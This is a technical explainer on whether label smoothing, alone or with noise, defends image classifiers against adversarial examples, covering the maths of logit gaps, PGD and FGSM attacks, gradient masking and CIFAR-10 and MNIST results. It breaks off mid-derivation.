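# Label smoothing and random non-target label values as defences against adversarial examples

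## What are label smoothing and adversarial examples?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class. Label smoothing is a small change to how engineers train one. They label a training picture of a cat as very probably a cat, rather than certainly one, and spread the remaining probability over the other classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The two ideas began separately, but in 2016 researchers reported that networks trained with label smoothing were somewhat harder to fool. The result was attractive because label smoothing takes almost no extra effort to apply, but researchers have disagreed since about how much of the protection is real.

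### Targets, losses and the smoothing formula

CIFAR-10 is the usual small test bed in this field. It holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. For each picture a network computes ten scores, the logits. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax function turns these logits zᵢ into probabilities:

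pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

That gives 84% for cat, 11% for dog and about 0.6% for each of the rest. Adding the same number to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. It is therefore natural to track the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the logit of a given wrong class. In the example, the gap is 2 for dog and 5 for ship.

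Training compares these probabilities with a target, usually the one-hot target, which is 1 for cat and 0 for the other nine classes. The comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where qᵢ is the target's entry for class i. With a one-hot target, only the correct class's term remains, so the loss on the cat picture is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. The loss stays above zero for any finite logits, so widening the gaps between the cat logit and the others can always reduce it a little more.

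A soft target is any target that gives some probability to wrong classes. Label smoothing is the plainest kind. With K classes and a smoothing strength α between 0 and 1, the target is

- correct class: 1 − α + α/K
- every other class: α/K

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a weighted average of the one-hot target (weight 1 − α) and the uniform distribution (weight α). With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for cat is 0.91 and the target for each wrong class is 0.01. The loss on the example picture rises from 0.17 to 0.59. Once the logit for cat exceeds the others by a certain gap, further confidence increases the loss instead of reducing it.

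Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the formula this way, and so do Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. Other papers take an amount s away from the correct class and share it among the wrong classes only, so that the correct class gets 1 − s and each other class s/(K − 1). Setting the two wrong-class entries equal gives the conversion:

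s = α(K − 1)/K

The correct-class entries then agree too, because both targets sum to 1. The difference is small for light smoothing over many classes; with ten classes, α = 0.1 is equivalent to s = 0.09. It matters more for heavy smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the correct class gets 0.19 and each other class gets 0.09, but at s = 0.9 every class gets 0.1, so the target carries no information about the picture. Fu and colleagues smooth at α = 0.9, and a reader who mistook this for s would wrongly conclude that their training targets carried no such information. Smoothing strengths below are values of α unless stated otherwise.

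Some papers fit neither convention. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, describe soft labels with 0.9 for the correct class and 1/(10N) for each of the others, where N is the number of classes. These values sum to 1 − 1/(10N). Adding the missing 1/(10N) to the correct class gives ordinary label smoothing with α = 0.1.

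Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to stop their Inception image classifier from fitting its training data too closely (a regulariser), not to defend it against attacks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, smoothing at 0.1 lowered their error by about 0.2 percentage points. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) still classes label smoothing as a remedy for unreliable labels and puts defences against altered inputs in a different category. Label smoothing changes the training targets and leaves the pixels alone, so any protection against altered pixels has to come indirectly, through the effect of the new targets on the network.

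### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example matters only if the alteration is small, so every experiment fixes a perturbation limit ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which means that each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, may move up or down by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. (Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.) An ordinary network has essentially no defence against attacks within the 8/255 limit. Fu and colleagues trained a large standard network that classified 95.44% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but none correctly under attack.

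*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of such small changes to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and a linear score adds up the effects of all its inputs. If each of 3,072 input values shifts by ε in the direction that makes the score worse, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one.

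The same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells for every colour value whether raising it would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, in a single step. Crude as this is, it works well on undefended networks. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, used it on a network that read 99.51% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set correctly, and fooled it 88.03% of the time at ε = 0.3. (MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so experimenters allow a much larger ε there than on photographs.)

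Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the many-step version. From the current picture xₖ it takes a small step of size η along the sign of the gradient and then projects the result back inside the limit:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here Π is the projection and L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. A typical setting in Fu and colleagues' tests is 20 steps of ε/10 from a random starting point within the limit. These steps total 2ε, enough to move a value across the whole permitted range from −ε to +ε. Unlike FGSM, the attack can change direction between steps.

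The attacker also chooses which loss to maximise. The default is cross-entropy. Another option is the margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, which Fu and colleagues trace to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For the cat picture it is 3 − 5 = −2, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The attacker can also use random restarts, repeating the whole search from other random points and keeping any success. AutoAttack combines four attacks into a fixed set with no settings to tune. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

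All the gradient methods assume that the attacker has access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the defended model, with full access to its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on another model and then tries it on the defended one. This often works, because examples that fool one network tend to fool others, even those trained on different data. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a transfer attack on a network trained by the online service MetaMind. The attackers could see only the labels that the service returned for their queries. They trained a substitute model on those labels and computed adversarial examples on it. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of these examples.

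### Adversarial training, the expensive defence

The most direct defence is to show the network attacked pictures while it learns. In adversarial training, each batch of training pictures goes through an attack on the network as it currently stands, and the network then learns to give the attacked versions their correct labels. Formally this is a contest between two optimisers. For weights θ, a picture x with label y and a perturbation δ, training looks for

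min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

PGD or FGSM approximately solves the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training. Some versions, including the one Shafahi and colleagues give, mix the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones.

In an early test on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the misclassification of adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, according to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. But the choice of attack in the inner problem matters a lot. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a simple two-stage attack breaks networks trained only against FGSM, so serious adversarial training uses an iterative attack such as PGD. The setting they give for CIFAR-10 is seven PGD steps per batch, which adds seven gradient computations before each weight update.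 They estimate that training with strong attacks takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as standard training. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network scored 86.83% on clean CIFAR-10 images, nearly nine points below the undefended one.

### Why a robustness figure is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated ε. Users of the model want to know the share of pictures for which no adversarial example exists within that limit, but an attack cannot measure this. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, while a failed one may mean that the picture is safe or that the search was poor. Robust accuracy under any one attack can therefore only overstate the true figure, apart from sampling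 error in the test set, and a stronger attack can only bring the estimate closer.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained network kept 56.88% accuracy under FGSM, 51.24% under 20-step PGD and 49.13% under an attack with 20 restarts from specially chosen starting points. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and the bound tightened in the normal way, so the lowest figure is the best estimate. Combining the results of several attacks can tighten the bound further. If one attack breaks 40 pictures out of 100 and another breaks 45, with 20 in common, then 65 are breakable and true robust accuracy on that set is at most 35%, though neither attack alone got it below 55%. AutoAttack combines several attacks in this way and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all of them.

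The drop from 57% to 49% is modest because that model's gradients point attackers in useful directions. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. In an extreme case, if a network puts the cat's logit 110 above all the others, each wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Single precision rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero everywhere. FGSM then returns the picture unchanged, and the model scores as perfectly robust. Dividing every logit by ten would restore the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions or moving the boundary between cat and dog.

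The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applies it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The paper also gives the standard way around such defences, which is to create adversarial examples using a substitute model's gradients and then use them against the defended model. In the paper's tests, this transfer attack succeeded at rates of up to 71.25% against a defence set for perturbations of ε = 0.15, but a defence set for ε = 0.3 withstood it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* draws the general lesson that a transfer attack will defeat a defence that only makes adversarial examples harder to find and leaves the model's mistakes in place. Transfer attacks are therefore a useful check on white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so a white-box attack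 that does worse than a transfer attack has gone wrong somewhere.

Masking need not be deliberate. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that label smoothing can cause it and so inflate estimates of robustness.

### Smoothing becomes a defence

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow first proposed label smoothing as a defence against adversarial examples in "Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks" (2016), a chapter in *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow. Much of the chapter surveys adversarial examples, and Papernot and McDaniel refer readers to it for details of the attacks. The proposal grew out of an early preprint on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Label smoothing also provides soft targets, but without the need to train the first network. Shafahi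 and colleagues therefore describe it as a replacement for distillation that needs less computation.

The chapter used FGSM as its attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, whose preprint had prompted the work, summarise the finding as partial resistance to that attack. They had tried soft labels themselves on MNIST, with weaker results. Unlike FGSM, their iterative attack picked out the most influential pixels one after another and changed each by a large amount, altering up to 112 of the 784 pixels in a digit. It succeeded 95.89% of the time against the undefended network and 86% against the one trained on soft labels. It succeeded less than 1% of the time against the distilled network, although other attacks defeated distillation within the year.

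They interpreted the two results as showing that label smoothing can stop a simple attack that needs little computation, but not a powerful iterative one. That is plausible, but the attacks also differed in the kind of change they allowed, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference. Even so, by May 2018 Computer Vision News (2018) was presenting a software package that offered label smoothing as a ready-made defence, listed alongside adversarial training.

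## How does a softened target change the network?

The effect of label smoothing on a network is easiest to see with the loss written in terms of logit gaps. If gᵢ is the gap between the correct class and wrong class i, the cross-entropy loss with a one-hot target is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes. A wider gap always lowers this loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) contains a proof of the general point: once a classifier gets every training picture right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Take the cat picture from the previous section, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. Doubling them all cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, though the network has become no better at telling cats from dogs. In practice the logits stay finite because training ends, and because most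 engineers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Label smoothing was meant to stop this growth. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the preprint that introduced it, argues that very large gaps between logits make a network less able to adapt, because the gradient of the loss with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in size.

### The finite optimum

With a smoothed target, the loss becomes

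L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ)) + (α/K) Σ gᵢ

as Fu and colleagues show by substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy. The first term is the old loss. The second adds a cost of α/K for every unit of every gap. For the cat picture the gaps are 2 for dog and 5 for each of the other eight classes, 42 in all, so at α = 0.1 the second term adds 0.42. Doubling the logits now raises the loss, from 0.59 to 0.86.

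The slope of this loss with respect to a single gap is α/K − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to wrong class i. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss as long as pᵢ is above α/K, and raises it afterwards. In the cat picture, dog has a probability of 11%, well above the target of 1%, so training pushes the dog logit further from the cat logit. Ship has 0.6%, which is below the target, so training pulls the ship logit closer. The two effects balance only when every wrong class has probability exactly α/K, which leaves 1 − α + α/K for the correct class. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, the gap at that point is

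g* = ln((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = ln((K − α(K − 1)) / α)

The gradient of the loss is zero when the softmax output equals the smoothed target, and because the loss is convex in the logits, this is the minimum. With ten classes, the correct class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, when α = 0.1, and by ln 2.11, or about 0.75, when α = 0.9.

The optimum also makes all the gaps equal, which one-hot training does not. One-hot cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, not on how the wrong classes share the rest. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any given probability on the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when the wrong classes share the remainder evenly.

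*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) proves that mixing the one-hot target (weight 1 − α) with any other distribution (weight α) adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is α times the difference between the correct logit and a weighted average of all the logits, with the other distribution as the weights. Ordinary smoothing uses a uniform distribution, so the average is a plain one. An uneven distribution over the wrong classes sets a different gap between the correct logit and each wrong one.

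The penalty acts on the correct logit even when the network misclassifies the image. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the cat logit minus the dog logit is negative, and the smoothing term on its own falls as this gap becomes more negative. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) call this error amplification in *MaxSup*. The name overstates the effect, because the wrong top class always has a probability of at least 1/K, which is more than its target of α/K. The full loss therefore still pushes the network towards the right answer, only slightly less strongly. In their ImageNet ablation, removing only the error term raised accuracy from 75.91% to 75.98%, less than the variation they report between training runs.

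### Do real networks reach it?

This derivation uses only the loss function and assumes that the network can set the logits of each picture freely. A real network has shared weights and a finite training run, so it may not reach the predicted gap. Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of the logits in networks trained at different smoothing strengths. The table compares the width of that range with the gap the formula predicts for ten classes.

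| α | Predicted gap | Lowest and highest logit | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The agreement is good. The measured width is always larger, by at most 12%, which is expected because the measured range covers many pictures and not just a typical one.

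He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison on ImageNet, using pictures outside the training set. They took 0.1 from the correct class and shared it among the 999 wrong ones, which is almost exactly α = 0.1 and gives a predicted gap of 9.1. They measured how far the highest logit stood above the average of the rest. In the smoothed network the values centred on the predicted 9.1, with fewer extreme cases than in a network trained on one-hot targets.

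### From logit gaps to pixels

Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap. This was surprising, because one would expect a large lead over the other classes to be harder to overturn. They wondered whether shrinking the gap directly, through label smoothing, would give the same protection with less computation.

To work out what protection requires, they treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of a picture. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ. To a first approximation, the gap between the correct class y and a wrong class j changes by δ · (∇z_y − ∇z_j), where ∇z is the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. The most damaging choice, much as in FGSM, is to move every pixel value by the full ε against the sign of this difference. That reduces the gap by ε times the L1 norm of the difference, the gradient gap. The classifier changes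 its answer once the reduction exceeds the logit gap, so the perturbation needed is about

ε_L ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

that is, the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, taken for whichever wrong class makes it smallest. Suppose, for illustration, that the cat picture has a gradient gap of 100 between cat and dog. The logit gap is 2, so a perturbation of 0.02, about 5/255, is enough to turn the cat into a dog, well inside the usual limit of 8/255.

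Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by counting the pictures for which ε_L exceeded the limit and comparing the count with accuracy under actual attacks. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the estimated accuracy was 54.97%, and the measured accuracy was 56.22% and 55.57% under attacks on two different losses. The estimate was much less accurate on MNIST, where the limit was 0.3. It gave 56.73% for an adversarially trained network that kept about 95%. They call the estimate a good ballpark figure for MNIST too, but it was off by nearly forty points, because a straight-line approximation works over short distances and 0.3 is too far.

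Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) had already given a rigorous version of the ratio in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They proved that no perturbation smaller than the ratio can change the decision, provided that the denominator is the largest gradient gap anywhere in a ball around the picture and the perturbation stays inside the ball. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound is exact. For a deep network, the largest gradient gap is hard to compute. They worked it out for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. The simple estimate uses the gradient at the picture itself, so it will make the network look much safer than it is if the logits are flat there and steep a short distance away.

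### Why small logits alone protect nothing

Multiplying every logit in a network by the same positive constant c multiplies both the logit gap and the gradient gap by c, so their ratio stays the same. Even without a linear approximation, exactly the same perturbations fool the network, because the order of the logits stays the same for every picture and so does every decision.

Smoothing therefore helps only if the gradient gap falls by a larger factor than the logit gap. In the table, the range of the logits falls by a factor of about 26 between α = 0 and α = 0.9. If the gradient gap falls by the same factor, the network is no more robust, so the shrinkage alone is not evidence of robustness.

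Shafahi and colleagues' linear approximation estimates the perturbation needed to change a prediction as the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. Goibert and Dohmatob credit this approximation but replace the logit gap with 1, and conclude that smoothing adds robustness by reducing the gradient gap. Under their formula, dividing all the logits by ten would appear to make any network ten times as robust, even though it would leave every decision boundary in place. Fu and colleagues use a one-dimensional sketch in which the smoothed network has a smaller range of logits and decision boundaries that lie further apart. Both can happen together, but the smaller range cannot move the boundaries, so the logit curves must also have changed shape.

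Rescaling the logits does affect gradient attacks, because very large logits can mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, avoids this problem by using a loss built from a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling doesn't change. Smoothed networks should not have this problem, since their logits are small. If smoothing misleads gradient attacks, as Fu and colleagues' results suggest, it must do so in some other way.

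There is a reasonable argument that the gradient gap should fall faster than the logit gap. Smoothing trains the network towards the same fixed set of logits on every cat picture. A network that achieved this by being constant over a whole region of cat pictures would have almost no gradient there, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap would be very large. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier similarly, as nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them. With one-hot training, by contrast, the network can always lower the loss a little more by making the logits steeper.

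The argument is weak because the targets apply only at the training pictures. They fix the values of the logits there, but not how steeply the logits change between those pictures. A network can give every training picture of a cat a gap of exactly 4.5, and the gap can still drop steeply in directions that the training pictures don't cover. An attacker can choose those directions. The derivation proves an optimum for the numerator of the ratio, which is the gap, but it doesn't control the denominator, which is the slope.

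Label smoothing alone did not improve robustness when Shafahi and colleagues tested it on MNIST networks at α = 0.75, where the formula gives a logit gap of about 1.5. The gradient gap shrank, but the logit gap shrank enough to cancel the benefit, and robustness fell very slightly. Robustness improved only when they also added random noise to the training images. Adversarial training also shrank both gaps, but it shrank the gradient gap much more. They attribute the smaller logit gap to the loss, because a network that attacks often fool has a lower loss if it is less certain. If so, the small logit gap is a by-product of adversarial training, and reproducing it with label smoothing may not give the same protection.

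### Tighter clusters inside the network

The equal gaps also affect the layers below the logits. The last layer of a classifier usually computes each logit as the product of a feature vector x, which the earlier layers produce from the picture, and a template w for the class. The squared distance between the two is

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x · w + ‖w‖²

The first term is the same for all classes, and the last usually varies little between them. A high logit therefore means the features lie close to the template, and equal logits for the wrong classes mean the features lie equally far from all the wrong templates. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, used this informal argument to predict that smoothing would pull the pictures of each class into a compact cluster, with the clusters evenly spaced.

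They tested the prediction by projecting the features for three classes at a time onto the plane through the three templates. On CIFAR-10, one-hot training gave broad clusters for airplanes, automobiles and birds. Smoothing at α = 0.1 gave tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle, although accuracy hardly changed (86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it). They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with different architectures. Two breeds of poodle were an exception. One-hot training placed them side by side, with a gradual transition towards the tench, a fish. With smoothing they formed an arc at a constant distance from the tench, so the features no longer showed how much a given poodle resembled a fish.

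Müller and colleagues also tried to measure the loss of information. They took 300 training pictures of airplanes and 300 of dogs, applied random crops and flips, and estimated how much the difference between the two logits revealed about which of the 600 pictures was the input. In the smoothed network, the estimate rose early in training and then fell to slightly above ln 2 (one bit), which is just enough to tell an airplane from a dog. The estimate relies on a Gaussian approximation, so the exact value is less reliable than the downward trend.

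Later studies confirm the tight clusters but differ on what they mean. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced them on ImageNet and emphasised that similar classes also move further apart, making them easier to distinguish. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) found compact clusters on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and treated their even spacing as a defect because it erases the relations between classes. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that smoothing reduced the spread within classes on ImageNet validation pictures from 0.331 to 0.254. It also made the features less useful for other tasks. A simple classifier built on them reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.4% for features from one-hot training.

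Guo and colleagues proved part of this for a simplified model in which the features are free variables instead of the output of a network. With weight decay, the best solutions for both one-hot and smoothed targets put all the images of a class at a single point and space the classes evenly. The analysis also implies that training converges faster with smoothing. In their experiments with real networks, smoothing at α = 0.05 got closer to this arrangement, and did so sooner, but these results are only observations because the proof does not cover the layers that turn pixels into features.

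Those layers are the ones that matter for robustness. A wide margin between clusters does not protect the network if a small change to the pixels can move the features across it, and the tight clusters were seen in unaltered training pictures. Even on ordinary validation pictures, Müller and colleagues saw one of the tight CIFAR-100 clusters spread out towards the centre. Label smoothing also did not help on CIFAR-10 pictures with random corruptions such as noise and blur, which are a much weaker test than an attack. Zhou and colleagues found an average error of 35.9% on these pictures with label smoothing and 35.4% without.

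### Label smoothing as compression

Müller and colleagues suggested that the lost information might connect smoothing to the information bottleneck, a theory of learning in which the ideal summary of an input keeps as much information as possible about the label for a given amount of information about the input. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, proved this connection under two assumptions, that no input appears in the training set with two different labels and that the network is flexible enough to produce any output for any training input. The summary is the network's output, treated as a class drawn at random from the softmax probabilities. The best one-hot solution keeps all the information about the label and nothing else about the input. As α rises from 0 to 1, the best smoothed solution gradually loses information about the label, but it remains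 an ideal summary for the amount of information it keeps about the input.

With ten equally common classes, the label carries 3.3 bits of information. The optimal output retains 2.6 bits at α = 0.1 and only about 0.05 at α = 0.9. Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower pictures, and the networks' outputs on the training data fell on the predicted line.

The theorem is correct, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, because the scaling argument applies here as well. Dividing all the logits of a network with equal logit gaps by a constant makes its random draws less informative and moves it down the same line, but does not change which class has the highest logit for any picture. An output can therefore lose nearly all of its 3.3 bits in this sense without any decision changing.

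Kudo has experimental evidence, but no proof, that smoothing also compresses the features inside the network. In one experiment, networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures partly covered by handwritten digits, and a second model then predicted the digit from the features just below the logits. Smoothing made the digit much harder to recover, so the features had become less sensitive to an irrelevant part of the picture. Kudo notes that a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant information in its inner layers, and that the theory does not yet explain why real networks compress both. Kudo also leaves open why other information-bottleneck methods have improved adversarial robustness in published tests, while the one result on smoothing that Kudo cites found that it made networks easier to attack.

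## Can smoothing replace adversarial training?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a method that protected equally well with much less would be valuable. In a 2019 paper subtitled "A Replacement for Adversarial Training?", Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the answer was mostly yes. Their method smooths the labels much more heavily than usual and adds random noise to the training images. Their claim is the strongest made for label smoothing as a defence, and it has not held up well.

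Earlier results gave little reason to expect smoothing to succeed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier whose standard training included label smoothing and dropout (switching off random units during training). Leaving out one or both raised accuracy on attacked images by 1 to 1.5 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.1 to 0.5. They give a single range for the two methods, so the share due to smoothing is unknown. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (*Efficient Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) also found that simple regularisers can make a network easier to attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (*Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018) tried label smoothing on an ImageNet network, and its accuracy under PGD was only 1.6%.

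### Logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues had more success with logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits directly. They came to it indirectly. As a control for another experiment, they had penalised the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training pictures, usually of different classes. To their surprise, MNIST networks trained with this penalty, called clean logit pairing, resisted PGD well. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, and tried penalising their size instead. In the form given by Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, the loss becomes

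L + (λ/2) Σ zᵢ²

where L is the usual cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like label smoothing, squeezing has a finite optimum. Setting the gradient to zero gives a logit of (1 − p)/λ for the correct class, where p is its probability, and −pᵢ/λ for each wrong class i. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the correct logit ends up about 1.5 above the others, almost exactly where label smoothing puts it at α = 0.75.

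Label smoothing allows logits in the thousands as long as the gaps between them produce the smoothed label probabilities, whereas logit squeezing pulls the logits themselves towards zero.

A network trained with logit squeezing and random noise added to the training images kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Noise alone gave about 25%. Kannan and colleagues hoped that such methods would lead to defences that were "essentially free".

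Small logits cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling a network's logits leaves its decisions unchanged. Kanai and colleagues tested another way of making logits small on CIFAR-10. They passed each score through tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by a constant just before softmax. This caps the logits, but training can still lower the loss by making the scores before tanh larger. Under 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255, networks with small capped logits remained vulnerable when the scores before tanh were large.

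### What the noise adds

Shafahi and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel of the training images. The table gives some of their MNIST results at ε = 0.3. The white-box attack is 40-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and the transfer attack is PGD computed on an ordinary network.

| Training | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, no noise | 0.0% | 29.3% |
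| No smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 11.8% | 89.7% |
| α = 0.2, σ = 0.5 | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| α = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| α = 0.95, σ = 0.3, longer training | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial training | 93.2% | 96.8% |

Without noise, white-box accuracy was 0% at every smoothing strength tested. Smoothing and noise together did far better than either alone, though the best result was about ten points below adversarial training. Accuracy depended much more on the amount of noise (σ) than on the exact smoothing strength (α). At α = 0.2, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 lifted accuracy from 15.6% to 76.9%. At σ = 0.5, raising α from 0.2 to 0.95 cuts the predicted logit gap from 3.7 to 0.4, yet robust accuracy stayed between 74% and 79% for the same length of training.

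Adding label smoothing to noise raised white-box accuracy by 65 points or more but did not improve transfer accuracy, whereas adversarial training did. If smoothing had removed adversarial examples, transfer accuracy should also have risen at least somewhat. The results are consistent with smoothing only making the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker. They do not prove this, because a transfer attack from an ordinary network is weak and might miss a real improvement.

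Shafahi and colleagues explain the benefit of noise through their linear estimate, the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. In their MNIST measurements at α = 0.75, adding noise sharply reduced the gradient gap because the gradients of the individual logits became smaller and pointed in more similar directions. If the gradients for a 3 and an 8 are nearly parallel, a pixel change that lowers one logit also lowers the other, so the attacker gains little. Squeezing with noise also shrank the gradients, but it widened the logit gap instead of aligning the gradients.

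Their explanation is that the penalties flatten the network only around the training pictures, while attacked pictures lie slightly outside the set of natural-looking pictures. Noisy pictures also lie outside this set, so training on them extends the flat region to where attackers search. This would address a weakness in the argument for smoothing alone, since the targets do not control how the logits change between training pictures. The explanation also fits their finding that light noise worked better against FGSM and heavier noise against iterative attacks.

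Random noise rarely moves a picture far in the direction an attacker would choose. FGSM can move all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 in the harmful direction. With noise at σ = 0.5, some pixels move in the harmful direction and others move back, so the average movement in that direction is typically only about 0.018. Noise that matched the attack's average of 0.3 would be a 17-standard-deviation event. Training on noise can therefore make a network flat in most directions around a picture but leave it steep in the worst one, which adversarial training searches for directly.

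### Two losses on CIFAR-10

The boldest claims came from experiments on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues compared their networks with an adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2017. They estimated that its 80,000 training iterations took as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones, while most of their own networks trained for 80,000 or 160,000. In the table, σ is on the 0–255 colour scale, β is the strength of logit squeezing in their version of the penalty, and both attacks are 20-step PGD.

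| Training | Clean pictures | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, σ = 30 | 91.1% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| α = 0.8, σ = 30, longer training | 90.2% | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| α = 0.95, σ = 40, longer training | 86.1% | 46.8% | 19.3% |
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

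The network with α = 0.95 and σ = 30 beats adversarial training by eight points under the cross-entropy attack but loses by six under the margin-loss attack. Both attacks search the same pictures within the same limit, so the cross-entropy attack missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test pictures. The adversarially trained network's two scores differ by only one point. The smoothed network's 13-point gap suggests that the cross-entropy gradient was misleading, and a stronger attack might lower its margin-loss score as well.

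The likely cause is in the gradient that the attacker follows. For a picture of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

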